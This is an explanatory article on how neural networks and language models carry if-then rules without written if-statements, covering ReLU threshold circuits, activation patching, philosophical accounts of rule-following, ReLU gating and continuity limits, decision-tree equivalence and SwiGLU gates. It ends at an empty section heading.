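# How neural networks carry if-then rules without if-statements, and what mechanistic explanations of this can show

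## What does it mean for a neural network to follow an if-then rule?

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mainly on a large collection of numbers, its weights and biases, and very little on instructions that anyone wrote for the task. A training procedure sets these numbers by running the network on one example after another, measuring how wrong each output was, and shifting every number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Language models, the networks behind chatbots, are trained mostly to predict the next piece of a text.

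Nobody writes "if the number is greater than 5, say dog, otherwise cat" into the learned part of a neural network. But if a prompt contains that sentence and a number, a current language model will answer "dog" when the number is 8 and "cat" when it is 3. Some part of the network's computation must depend on whether the condition holds. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that examines the insides of trained networks to learn how they compute their outputs, tries to find that part. Whether it should count as a rule depends partly on how the network works and partly on what "rule" means, which philosophers were debating long before language models existed.

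### Neurons, biases and ReLU

The basic unit of a network is the neuron, which despite its name is a short piece of arithmetic. It takes some input numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products, and adds one more number, the bias:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

An activation function then turns z into the neuron's output. The simplest one in common use is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

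Suppose a neuron's only input is x, the number in the dog/cat rule, and it has a weight of 1 and a bias of −5. Its output is max(0, x − 5). When x is 3, the sum is −2, so the output is 0. When x is 8, the output is 3. The neuron is off when x is 5 or less and on when x is greater than 5. The bias sets this threshold, so a bias of −7 would move it to 7.

To turn the neuron's output into a word, let that output be the score for "dog", fix the score for "cat" at 0.5, and have the network output whichever word scores higher. Then 6 gives "dog" (1 against 0.5), 5 gives "cat" (0 against 0.5), and the network gets every whole number right. But it wrongly gives "cat" for 5.3, because the score for "dog" is only 0.3. The network as a whole switches from "cat" to "dog" at 5.5, which tests on whole numbers alone would not reveal.

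### Inside a transformer

Most language models are transformers, a design that passes text through a stack of layers. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes the process for non-technical readers. The model first splits the text into tokens, which may be words or fragments of words (Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four). It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and the layers revise that vector one after another. A last step converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the software uses those scores to choose the next token. It then appends that token to the text and runs the whole model again to produce the one after it.

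The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. It is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) stress in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the stream itself does no processing. A layer reads from the stream by taking weighted sums of its entries and writes to it by adding a vector, so information stays there until a later layer cancels it. The stream has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

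Two kinds of component do the reading and writing. Attention heads move information between positions. For the current position, a head works out how well each available position matches a query, turns the matches into weights that add up to 1, and copies over a mix of what it finds there. If Aᵢⱼ is the weight that position i gives to position j, and vⱼ is the vector that the head reads at j, the mix is

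rᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ

A position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The other component, the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, processes each position separately. It contains neurons of the kind described above, typically four times as many as the residual stream has entries.

This division of labour constrains how a transformer could apply the dog/cat rule. The digit 8 is at one position, and the model produces the answer at a later one. MLP layers cannot move information between positions, so at least one attention head has to move either the digit itself or the result of checking whether it is greater than 5.

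Elhage and colleagues left MLP layers out of most of their analysis because they had made much less progress with them. In their review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) still describe these layers as hard to interpret, because they must represent far more concepts than they have neurons, and a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. This makes if-then rules harder to find, since the neurons that switch on and off are in the MLP layers.

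### Circuits, ablation and activation patching

A circuit is a set of components and connections that researchers think produces a particular behaviour. A component can be active during a behaviour without contributing to it, so researchers test a proposed circuit by altering parts of the network while it runs and checking how the output changes.

Ablation is the blunt way to do this. It overwrites a component's output to see what stops working. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider mean ablation slightly more principled, since zero isn't inherently a neutral value for an activation (any number or vector the network computes on its way to the output). Both versions remove all the information the component was carrying.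 When a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", its activations encode that the text is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum and that the sentence concerns a location. Losing any of this information might make the answer wrong.

Activation patching is more selective. The experimenter picks two prompts that differ in one respect, say "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in", runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves the activations. The experimenter then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt, replacing one activation with its saved counterpart. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the saved activation carried information about the landmark. Repeating the swap for each layer and position shows where the difference between the prompts affects the output. If the experimenter replaces the Louvre prompt with an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt, the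 same procedure shows where the model represents the language. Patching cannot locate anything that the two prompts have in common.

The direction of the copying also matters. Suppose that component C switches on only when A and B are both on, and that all three are on in a normal ("clean") run and off in a run on an altered ("corrupted") prompt. Copying A's clean activation into the corrupted run leaves C off, because B is still off. Copying A's corrupted activation into the clean run switches C off. An experimenter who patched single components only from clean to corrupted would miss both A and B. If C needed only one of the two, patching in that direction would find them both, and patching in the opposite direction would miss them. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore treat clean-to-corrupted patching as a test of whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and corrupted-to-clean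 patching as a test of whether it is necessary to maintain one. Both tests give evidence only about the kind of prompt that the experimenter used.

With the dog/cat rule, an experimenter might copy an activation from a run on the number 3 into a run on the number 8. If the output changes from "dog" to "cat", the activation depends on the number. It could encode the number itself, the fact that the number is not greater than 5, or the chosen output "cat", and the experimenter can't tell which from this one patch.

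### Four senses of "conditional"

The rule comes from *Test, then Route* (Thavarasa and Sukumar, 2026), which gave it to language models as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat" and used patching to see how they carried it out. Saying that a network "has" this rule could mean any of four things.

In the weakest sense, a network follows an if-then rule when its behaviour fits the rule, such as by outputting "dog" for numbers above 5 and "cat" for the rest. A table with one entry for each of the ten digits fits this rule on single digits, though it contains nothing like a comparison with 5. The tiny network with the constant 0.5 fits the rule on all whole numbers. But it fits "if the number is at least 6" equally well, and when fractions are included, it fits "if the number is greater than 5.5" better than either.

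A stored rule is a conditional that training has built into the weights. For example, a network trained on thousands of pairs such as 8 and "dog" or 3 and "cat" might learn to choose the word by comparing the number with a threshold. Its input is only a number, so the rule is not in the prompt. Changing the threshold would require retraining the network or editing its weights by hand.

When a rule is written in the prompt, editing one character can change its threshold. The same weights have to produce "dog" for the number 4 when the prompt has "greater than 3" and "cat" when it has "greater than 5". Thavarasa and Sukumar point out that most of the circuits researchers have described are instead stored mechanisms that a prompt only triggers. When the prompt supplies the condition and both answer words, and these vary from one prompt to the next, the model has to assemble the computation as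 it runs, and a correct answer does not show how it does so.

Conditional inference differs from following a rule in a prompt because it starts from a statement that is true or false, rather than an order that a model can obey or disobey. Suppose a model reads that, on a certain list, every number greater than 5 has the word "dog" beside it and every other number has "cat". Given the number 8, it follows that the word is "dog", which looks just like carrying out an order. Given the word "cat", it follows that the number is 5 or less, but this requires reasoning from the outcome back to the condition. If the statement didn't mention the other numbers, the word "dog" would not show that the number is greater than 5, since smaller numbers might also have "dog" beside them. A mechanism that takes in numbers and outputs words could do so perfectly and still be unable to work out what a word implies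 about the number.

### Fitting and guiding

The philosopher W. V. Quine's terms "fitting" and "guiding" separate the weakest of these senses from the others. In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970), Quine imagined two systems of English grammar that allow exactly the same sentences. The boys at one Danish school learn English by one system, the boys at another school learn it by the other, and they all end up sounding alike. Both systems fit the speech of all the boys, but each guides only the half who learned by it. Quine wrote that fitting is "a matter of true description", whereas guiding is "a matter of cause and effect".

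Quine also held that a rule guides behavior only if the behaver knows the rule and can state it. By that standard no rule guides the tiny network, which cannot state anything. A language model given a rule in its prompt can recite the rule on request, but the rule may play no part in its answers. If the prompt also contains worked examples, for instance, the model could in principle take its answer from the example with the nearest number. Because a model can state a rule without acting on it, the causal half of Quine's definition is the one that matters for explaining a network.

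Quine was criticizing the linguist Noam Chomsky, who held that native speakers have rules of grammar implicitly in mind, which guide their speech although they cannot put them into words. Quine did not rule this out, but he asked for evidence. If two grammars allow the same sentences, he thought, evidence that a speaker is using one and not the other would have to come from how the speaker is disposed to behave, beyond accepting some sentences and rejecting others. According to King, in *Quine and Chomsky*, the general view is that Chomsky answered Quine adequately, but King disagrees.

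A stored rule in a network occupies the same middle ground, but the evidence is easier to get because an experimenter can intervene inside the network. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues this using the philosopher Martin Davies's account of tacit knowledge. Budding's example is an image classifier whose behaviour fits both "pointy ears mean cat" and "slitted pupils mean cat". Pictures of animals with mixed features would distinguish the two descriptions, but both would still describe only behaviour. Davies also requires that cases following a common pattern have a common cause inside the system. A network that has memorised its examples has a separate cause for each. The two kinds of network can behave identically but respond differently to intervention, because changing a common cause alters every answer that depends on it, while changing one memorised pair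 alters only one answer. In the tiny dog/cat network, shifting the bias from −5 to −7 changes the answers for both 6 and 7 to "cat". Making the same change in the ten-entry table requires rewriting two entries.

Davies denied that networks of the usual kind could meet his conditions. Their representation of "coffee" differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the inputs share no fixed property that could set off the same process each time. Budding replies that language models give similar inputs nearby vectors, and that nearness is enough. In the supporting experiment, researchers edited a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in a different city, and the change carried over to paraphrases they had not used in the edit. Budding calls this evidence preliminary, which seems right, because it suggests a common cause behind many wordings of one fact, whereas a rule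 about numbers has to cover an open-ended range of cases.

Intervention mostly gives Quine what he asked for, because it distinguishes a shared mechanism from a list through observable changes in output. If a network only receives whole numbers, intervention cannot determine whether it follows "greater than 5" or "at least 6", because the same mechanism fits both rules, and there may be no fact about which one it follows.

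### Why some rules have to be in the machinery

One might still feel that a real rule is one that is written down somewhere, as in a computer program, and that a network has at best an imitation. A short comic dialogue from 1895 makes trouble for this idea. Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, has Achilles try to talk the Tortoise through a step in Euclid:

- (A) Any two things that both match a third in size match one another.
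- (B) Two sides of a certain triangle both match some third thing in size.
- (Z) Those two sides match one another.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but declines to accept Z. A further statement, C, seems to be missing: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C and still declines Z. Achilles then adds D: if A and B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants that too. When the narrator returns some months later, Achilles has written down a thousand and one steps, with several million to come.

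In their introduction *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, Abeles and Moktefi (2017) report that no reply to Carroll's dialogue of the same name appeared in his lifetime, and that philosophers of logic now treat it as a classic. Philosophers disagree about its moral. Peter Winch, quoted in Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles*, took the moral to be that learning to infer "is learning to do something", while Isashiki Takahiro concluded in 1999 that every earlier explanation had failed. A modest version of Winch's reading is enough here. Each new line in the notebook is one more thing to accept, and someone still has to accept it and draw the conclusion.

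The same is true of a rule in a prompt. Below the dog/cat rule and the number 8, a user could type "if the rule above holds and the number is 8, the answer is dog", and then another line about that line. The weights would still have to turn all this text into an answer, so following a rule in a prompt always depends on something stored in the weights.

In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn cited Carroll in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* for the point that a computer cannot have all its rules in explicit form. Some of its functions must be wired in, and the whole program can be if the computer never needs to examine or modify it. Fodor and Pylyshyn were attacking neural networks as a theory of the mind, so they had no motive to help the opposing case.

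A written if-statement also becomes a series of hardware operations. To execute "if x > 5", a processor typically subtracts 5 from x, sets a few one-bit switches according to whether the result is negative or zero, and uses those switches to determine which instruction to run next. Transistors carry out these steps, and the word "if" appears in none of them. A neuron with a weight of 1 and a bias of −5 performs the same subtraction. The lack of written if-statements in a network is therefore not evidence for or against its having rules. In ordinary software, a person can usually find the line of source code behind a given branch, but finding any rule that a trained network follows requires searching through its numbers.

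## Which if-then rules can weights, biases and thresholds carry?

Anyone searching a trained network for a rule needs some idea of what a rule looks like in numbers. The easiest way to get that idea is to choose the numbers by hand, starting with the dog/cat rule.

The one-neuron version of that rule has an awkward output: 1 for the number 6, 3 for 8 and 95 for 100. A later layer that only needs to know whether the number is greater than 5 would have to cope with all these sizes. Subtracting a second neuron fixes this:

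s = ReLU(x − 5) − ReLU(x − 6)

When x is 5 or less, both neurons output 0, so s is 0. When x is 8, the neurons output 3 and 2, so s is 1. It stays at 1 for every larger number because both outputs grow at the same rate. For whole numbers, s is 1 if x is greater than 5 and 0 otherwise.

Between 5 and 6, only the first neuron is on and s rises linearly, so an input of 5.3 gives 0.3. Larger weights make the rise steeper. For example, 10·ReLU(x − 5) − 10·ReLU(x − 5.1) reaches 1 at 5.1 instead of 6. But however large the weights are, an interval of inputs still gives values between 0 and 1.

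### Logic from thresholds

In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts worked out what networks of simple on/off units could compute. *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (Dehghani, 2026) describes these units as having excitatory and inhibitory inputs. A unit fires one time step after enough of its excitatory inputs are active, but a single active inhibitory input prevents it from firing, however strong the excitation.

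A unit with two excitatory inputs and a threshold of two computes AND. Lowering the threshold to one makes it compute OR. To compute NOT, a unit needs an always-on excitatory input and an inhibitory input from the signal it negates.

Weights, biases and thresholds can carry any rule whose inputs and answer are all yes or no. A network can use a small AND circuit for each row of the rule's truth table where the answer is yes, and join those circuits with OR. Each AND circuit carries an if-then rule for one combination of inputs, such as "if a and c are on and b is off, answer yes". Dehghani stresses that this proves only that a circuit exists. The circuit may be enormous, since twenty inputs already give more than a million rows.

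ReLU neurons can also compute NOT, AND and OR when their inputs are 0 or 1. "Not a" is 1 − a, "a and b" is ReLU(a + b − 1), and "a or b" is 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b).

### When the rule can be swapped

Now suppose that the two words can change places, so that large numbers sometimes get "dog" and sometimes "cat". Let m be 1 for the original mapping and 0 for the swapped one. There are four cases:

| Number | s | Mapping | m | Answer |
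|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or less | 0 | swapped | 0 | dog |
| greater than 5 | 1 | swapped | 0 | cat |
| 5 or less | 0 | original | 1 | cat |
| greater than 5 | 1 | original | 1 | dog |

The answer is "dog" exactly when s and m agree, and no single threshold unit can compute that. A threshold unit calculates w₁s + w₂m + b and outputs "dog" when the total is positive. In the two "dog" cases the totals are b and w₁ + w₂ + b. In the two "cat" cases they are w₁ + b and w₂ + b. Each pair adds up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b. If both "dog" totals are positive, the "cat" totals must also add up to a positive number, so at least one of them is positive and the unit gets that case wrong. The four cases are the corners of a square with the "dog" corners on one diagonal, and no straight line can separate them from the "cat" corners.

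This is the XOR problem with the outputs swapped. XOR, or "exclusive or", is 1 when its two inputs differ. Dehghani gives a similar proof that one weighted threshold unit cannot compute XOR.

One extra neuron solves the problem:

1 − s − m + 2·ReLU(s + m − 1)

Without the last term, the formula gives 1 when s and m are both 0, 0 when they differ, and −1 when they are both 1. Only the −1 is wrong. The last term corrects it to 1 by adding twice the output of ReLU(s + m − 1), the AND gate from above, which is on only when s and m are both 1.

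Another solution is 1 − ReLU(s − m) − ReLU(m − s), which subtracts 1 whenever one of the two inputs exceeds the other. Neither of its neurons computes AND. The two circuits give the same answers in all four cases and differ only on inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. When s and m are both 0.5, for example, the earlier circuit gives 0 and this one gives 1. Someone who saw only the answers "dog" and "cat" could not tell which circuit had produced them.

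In both circuits, the test and the routing are separate steps. The neurons that calculate s have to come before the ones that combine it with m. In McCulloch and Pitts's networks, each unit takes one time step, so a signal on a shorter path needs extra relay units to delay it. In a transformer, m can stay in the residual stream while an earlier layer calculates s.

XOR is the textbook example of the limits that Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Those limits apply to a single layer of adjustable weights, as in the basic form of the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's learning machine of the late 1950s. Two stages of threshold units are enough for XOR. An OR unit fires if either input is on, and an AND unit blocks the output if both are on. The 1943 paper already included all the components this requires.

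The field lacked a way to find such weights from examples. Minsky and Papert did not supply one for networks with several layers, according to Dehghani. The method that became standard passes the error back through the layers to adjust the hidden neurons, and is usually credited to later work by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams.

### Choosing between two values

A prompt can name any two words as the possible answers, so a network that carries out prompt rules must both test the condition and let the right one of two values through while blocking the other. Multiplication could do this. If b and c are the two values, and s is 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't, then s·b + (1 − s)·c equals b in the first case and c in the second. But a ReLU layer multiplies its inputs only by fixed weights, so it cannot multiply s by b or c.

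A large constant gets around this. If b and c both lie between 0 and M, the choice is

ReLU(b − M(1 − s)) + ReLU(c − M·s)

An example has b = 3, c = 7 and M = 10. When s is 1, the first neuron receives 3 and outputs 3, while the second receives 7 − 10 = −3 and outputs 0, so the result is 3. When s is 0, the first receives 3 − 10 = −7 and outputs 0, while the second receives 7 and outputs 7, so the result is 7.

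Each neuron here is a gate, and the constant M acts as the inhibitory veto. Dehghani notes that a weighted sum reproduces the veto only if the negative weight is large enough. M must also be large enough. If b were 12, the blocked gate would wrongly add 12 − 10 = 2 to the answer.

The formula also fails when s is between 0 and 1, and the dog/cat test above gives s = 0.5 when x is 5.5. At s = 0.5, the gates receive −2 and 2, and the result is 2, which is not between the branch values 3 and 7. As s goes from 0 to 1, the output falls from 7 to 0 (at s = 0.7) and then climbs to 3. If 3 and 7 were codes for two words, an intermediate value of s could produce the code for a third word that is in neither branch.

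Gantumur (2026), in *Neural network realization of binary refinement iterates via a two-chart atlas selector*, uses a better-behaved switch. Written with the same letters, it is

b + ReLU(c − b − M·s) − ReLU(b − c − M·s)

This version also accepts negative values, and only the difference between b and c has to stay within M. Its output always stays within the range between the two branches. With 3 and 7, it gives 3 at s = 0.5 and 5 at s = 0.2. The 5 is still a blend that matches neither branch. Gantumur's proof that the switch is exact requires s to be 0 or 1, except where b and c are equal.

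Gantumur uses the switch to compute a family of functions from wavelet theory and geometric modelling. The computation requires reading binary digits of a position on a circle, and these digits jump as the position moves. Gantumur therefore describes every position in two coordinate systems that jump at different places. The network switches between them only where both are valid and give the same result, so s passing through 0.5 during the switch causes no error.

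*Learning piecewise-smooth dynamical systems* (2026) contains a similar gate, which is exact when the selector is 0 or 1 and the inputs are bounded. This kind of gate is not enough for systems that jump, such as a ball hitting the floor, so the paper adds a jump to the ReLU function itself.

### Branches have to meet

All these in-between answers occur because every ReLU network computes a continuous function, meaning that a small enough change in the input makes only a small change in the output. Weighted sums and ReLU both have this property, and stacking layers preserves it.

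Huybrechs (2025) shows in *On the algorithmic construction of deep ReLU networks* that a ReLU network can compute "if a(x) ≥ 0 then b(x) else c(x)" exactly only if b and c are equal wherever a(x) = 0. ReLU itself meets this condition because it computes "if x ≥ 0 then x else 0", and both branches give 0 at x = 0.

Suppose a car park charges 2 euros an hour for the first five hours and 3 euros an hour after that. The price is 2x up to five hours and 3x − 5 beyond, and at exactly five hours both formulas give 10. A network can calculate this price perfectly:

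10 + 3·ReLU(x − 5) − 2·ReLU(5 − x)

If the car park instead charged a flat 10 euros for up to five hours and 20 euros for longer stays, no ReLU network could give the correct price for every length of stay.

Agreement at the boundary is necessary, and Huybrechs shows how to build the network when some further assumptions hold:

- x is a single number within a bounded interval.
- a(x) is 0 at only one point in the interval, x*, and changes sign there. (If there are several such points, one can split the interval.)
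- Some positive multiple of a(x), say β·a(x), crosses b(x) − b(x*) at x*, so that it is larger on one side and smaller on the other. Likewise, some positive multiple γ·a(x) crosses c(x) − c(x*).

Write b̂ for b(x) − b(x*) and ĉ for c(x) − c(x*). If a(x) is positive to the right of x*, and β·a and γ·a are the larger functions there, the network is

b(x*) + β·ReLU(a) − ReLU(β·a − b̂) + ReLU(ĉ − γ·a) − γ·ReLU(−a)

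To the right of x*, the last two terms are 0 and the two before them add up to β·a − (β·a − b̂) = b̂, so the output is b(x). To the left, the last two terms add up to ĉ and the two before them are 0, so the output is c(x), provided that the branches meet at x*. With β = 4 and γ = 3, this is the car park formula before simplification. Other arrangements of signs have similar formulas. Huybrechs considers the crossing condition mild. The practical difficulty is finding β and γ, which requires knowledge of the functions involved.

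The formula gives a continuous function even when the branches do not meet, so in that case it is wrong somewhere. For the flat charges, b̂ and ĉ are both 0, so everything after the first term cancels and the network outputs 20 euros for every stay.

Sometimes the branches agree only because of what earlier layers calculated. Huybrechs builds a network for sines and cosines in which the two branches agree when the incoming pair of numbers is the sine and cosine of the correct angle. For other pairs they disagree, and the output may be unrelated to either function. This does no harm as long as the earlier layers never produce such pairs. A gate can therefore be exact on every input it normally receives and give meaningless output on other inputs.

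The dog/cat rule can work despite the continuity limit. On whole numbers the limit causes no trouble, because no input falls between 5 and 6. On fractions, the limit applies to the scores but not to the choice of word. If the score for "dog" is x − 5, the score for "cat" is 0 and ties go to "cat", then the choice switches from "cat" to "dog" as soon as x exceeds 5, though "dog" wins by only a tiny margin at first. The scores change smoothly, but picking the larger one is an abrupt step that takes place outside the network.

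### A network that sorts 16,384 numbers

Taking the larger of two numbers is an if-statement whose branches always meet: "if x ≥ y then x else y". To turn it into a neuron, Huybrechs subtracts y from both branches, which gives "if x − y ≥ 0 then x − y else 0". That is ReLU(x − y). Adding y back gives

max(x, y) = ReLU(x − y) + y

The larger of two numbers x and y is ReLU(x − y) + y. For 8 and 3 this gives 5 + 3 = 8, and for 3 and 8 it gives 0 + 8 = 8. The smaller number is y − ReLU(y − x). Both formulas need y to reach the next layer unchanged, either through a connection that skips the layer or as ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y), which uses two neurons. Four neurons can therefore put any two numbers in order.

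Some sorting methods consist only of such comparisons, made at positions fixed in advance. Huybrechs used one of them, bitonic sort, to write down a network that sorts 16,384 numbers exactly. It has 107 layers and 112 billion parameters, only 15.4 million of them nonzero. Each of 105 hidden layers makes 8,192 comparisons, which amounts to about 860,000 if-statements in all. On an ordinary ten-year-old desktop processor, constructing the network took less than eight minutes, and sorting a list takes about 30 milliseconds. Conventional sorting programs are much faster, but Huybrechs wasn't aiming for speed. He built the network without training and knows what every weight is for.

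This network is larger than many language models, yet a 22-line listing explains it completely. Size alone therefore doesn't make a neural network hard to understand, though people often blame it.

### Linear regions

A ReLU neuron outputs a weighted sum when it is on and zero when it is off. As long as the same neurons stay on, nothing in the network is conditional, and it computes weighted sums of weighted sums, which combine into one linear formula. A linear region is a set of inputs that share such a formula because they turn on the same neurons. When a change in the input turns a neuron on, the input crosses that neuron's activation boundary and enters another region.

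The test s has activation boundaries at x = 5 and x = 6, which create three linear regions. It equals 0 below 5, x − 5 between 5 and 6, and 1 above 6.

When there are two inputs, the activation boundary of a neuron in the first layer is a straight line across the plane. One line makes two regions. A second line that crosses it makes four. A third line that crosses both passes through three of those four regions and cuts each in two, so there are seven. Three neurons have eight on/off patterns, and in this arrangement one of the eight never occurs. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, give the general count for a single layer of m neurons with n inputs, when the boundaries are in no special position:

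C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n)

Here C(m, k) is the number of ways to pick k neurons out of m. For three neurons and two inputs, the sum is 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. (Hanin and Rolnick call these sets activation regions. They count two neighbouring ones as a single linear region if both happen to have the same formula, which is rare.)

The number of linear pieces can grow much faster with more layers, because a later neuron's boundary bends wherever it meets an earlier neuron's boundary. Huybrechs describes a well-known construction by Matus Telgarsky that repeats one if-statement: if x is less than ½, output 2x, otherwise output 2(1 − x). This folds the interval from 0 to 1 in half and stretches it back to full length. Each fold uses three neurons and doubles the number of linear pieces. Ten folds use 30 neurons and produce 1,024 pieces, whereas 30 neurons in one layer could produce at most 31.

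### Every network is a decision tree

An on/off pattern is a list of answers to yes-or-no questions, so a whole network can be written as a decision tree, as *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) showed. The first branching point tests whether the first neuron is on, the next tests the second neuron, and so on through all the layers. Each path fixes which earlier neurons are on, so the input to every later neuron becomes a weighted sum of the network's original inputs. The leaf at the end of each path holds the linear formula for that pattern. The tree gives exactly the same output as the network for every input, and *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) formally proves this for feedforward ReLU networks. With a smooth activation function, the tree would be infinitely wide.

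So every ReLU network is, in a precise sense, a collection of if-then rules. Does the collection explain anything?

A tiny network's if-then rules can be written out as a readable decision tree. Aytekin trained a network with four hidden neurons to output x², using leaky ReLU, which scales negative values down instead of setting them to zero. Four neurons with two cases each give 16 leaves, but many are impossible because their paths require contradictory conditions, such as x < −1.16 and x ≥ 0.32. After pruning, five leaves remained. The formulas of neighbouring leaves must agree where they meet. At x = 1 both give 0.64, although the right answer is 1. The tree also shows two faults that a handful of test cases might not reveal. Its boundaries are not symmetrical around 0, so the network has not learned that x and −x have the same square. Its outermost formulas are straight lines, so the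 errors grow without limit as x moves further from 0.

Such trees soon become unreadable. Aytekin points out that a first layer with 64 neurons means 2⁶⁴ branches before pruning. In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) keep only the branches that at least one training example reaches. Even so, they estimate from tests on smaller networks that converting a network with 10,000 hidden neurons would take between 31 and 630 gigabytes of memory. Each node is also hard to read because it compares a weighted sum of all the inputs with a threshold. Monke and colleagues acknowledge that their trees may be too complex to understand, and they condense them into scores for how much each input matters.

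A tree for the sorting network would be too long to read, and it would also leave out the method of sorting. Each possible order of the 16,384 incoming numbers requires different moves, so each needs its own leaf, and the number of orders has more than 60,000 digits. Every leaf would be correct ("if the numbers arrive in this order, rearrange them like so"), but even a reader with unlimited time would find no mention of comparing two numbers and putting the smaller one first. That method takes a few lines to write down and covers every case.

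Jaakkola and Lee point out in *Locally Constant Networks* that M neurons are enough to represent a decision tree with 2ᴹ leaves, because the leaves share parameters. Listing the leaves one by one hides this sharing. Budding's test for a general rule is whether cases with a common pattern have a common cause. By that test, the network can hold a general rule where the written-out tree has only separate entries.

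Even a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, has an exactly equivalent decision tree. The existence of such a tree therefore does not show whether a network compares numbers or has memorised a list.

McCulloch and Pitts distinguished an equivalent description from an explanation in their 1943 paper, which is reprinted in *Intelligence in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They replaced nets that change through learning with fictitious nets whose connections and thresholds stay fixed. Both kinds of net have the same logic, but they wrote that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation".

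### What training finds

Telgarsky's folds show how many linear regions a deep network can have. Hanin and Rolnick proved that, under reasonable conditions, networks with random starting weights have far fewer regions than the maximum on average. This average depends on the number of neurons and the number of inputs, but hardly on depth.

Even on a task that should favour having many regions, training increased their number only by a small factor. Hanin and Rolnick trained a network with three layers of 32 neurons to memorise random labels for random points in the plane. Their theory predicted about 4,608 regions at the start, roughly as many as a single layer of 96 neurons would produce. The number rose as the network memorised more points. The results were similar when they trained networks on images of handwritten digits, and when they replaced some of the correct labels with random ones.

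They explain that to create many regions, a neuron has to switch on and off many times as the input varies. This requires either very steep functions or finely coordinated weights. Telgarsky's folds are coordinated in this way, with every layer folding at exactly the right place. Random weights almost never have this coordination, and adjusting them gradually seems to have difficulty producing it.

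"Surprisingly few" regions can still be too many to read. Hanin and Rolnick counted regions in the plane, or along lines and flat slices through the space of images. The images have 784 pixels, and when a network has fewer neurons than inputs, their theorem allows as many regions as there are on/off patterns, which is 2⁹⁶ for 96 neurons. The networks were also small, and the theorem's conditions need not hold throughout training. The finding is good evidence that trained networks do not use the most elaborate constructions available to them, but it gives little reason to expect that we could list a large network's rules one by one.

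Even in Aytekin's example, training did not produce a rule that the network could have held. Four hidden neurons are enough for a perfectly symmetrical approximation of x². If the two neurons in the first layer take x and −x, the sum of their outputs is the same for 2 as for −2, so everything the second layer builds from that sum is symmetrical too. These weights would have captured the general fact that x and −x have the same square. Training on 5,000 examples instead led to weights that fit the curve piece by piece.

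Each circuit in this section is one way to compute its rule, and a trained network might use another. To compute agreement in the swapped dog/cat rule, for example, it might use the AND neuron, the pair of subtractions, or a separate neuron for each digit. Impossibility proofs, however, cover all weights, including any that training could reach. No amount of data will teach a single threshold unit to compute XOR, or a ReLU network to compute a discontinuous function.

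## What does the switching inside a language model?

Plain ReLU neurons have become rare in large language models. In most current open models, each MLP neuron multiplies two weighted sums. Attention heads also pass on some signals and hold others back, and some models have a router that selects which neurons run. All three are gates, because the input determines what they let through, but they differ in how sharply they switch.

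### Neurons that multiply

A SwiGLU neuron takes two weighted sums of the residual stream, the gate value g and the up value u. Its activation is

a = SiLU(g) · u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

SiLU (sigmoid linear unit) is a smooth version of ReLU. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. The neuron then multiplies a fixed output vector w by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream.

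| g | u | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 9.93 |
| −5 | 2 | −0.07 |
| −1 | −2 | 0.54 |

The gate is open in the first row and nearly shut in the second. SiLU dips a little below zero for negative inputs, reaching its lowest value of −0.28 at about g = −1.3. When g is only slightly negative, the gate therefore passes a small signal with its sign reversed, which is why the negative u in the third row gives a positive result.

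A neuron can push the residual stream in either direction along w, depending on the sign of its activation. With g = 5 and u = −2, the activation is −9.93, so the neuron subtracts 9.93w.

Multiplication makes it easier to choose between two values b and c. As before, s is 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't. One neuron has g = 10s and u = b, another has g = 10(1 − s) and u = c, and their output weights divide by 10. When s is 0, the first neuron blocks b completely, because SiLU(0) = 0. When s is 1, it passes 99.995% of b. With b = 3 and c = 7, the result is 3.00 or 7.00 to two decimal places, and at s = 0.5 it is 4.97, close to the midpoint. This method works for values of any size, without the ReLU version's constant M, which had to be larger than any value it might have to block.

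A single SwiGLU neuron can also compute the swapped dog/cat rule, where the answer is "dog" if s and m match. Set g = 2s − 1 and u = 2m − 1. The activation is 0.73 when both s and m are 1, 0.27 when both are 0, and negative when they differ. No single threshold unit can do this. The 0.27 is the product of two negative numbers, as in the third row of the table, so an analysis that treats every neuron with a negative gate as "off" would miss one of the two "dog" cases.

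SiLU curves everywhere, so a network of SiLU neurons has no linear regions to count, and its neurons are on to varying degrees.

### Thresholds without biases

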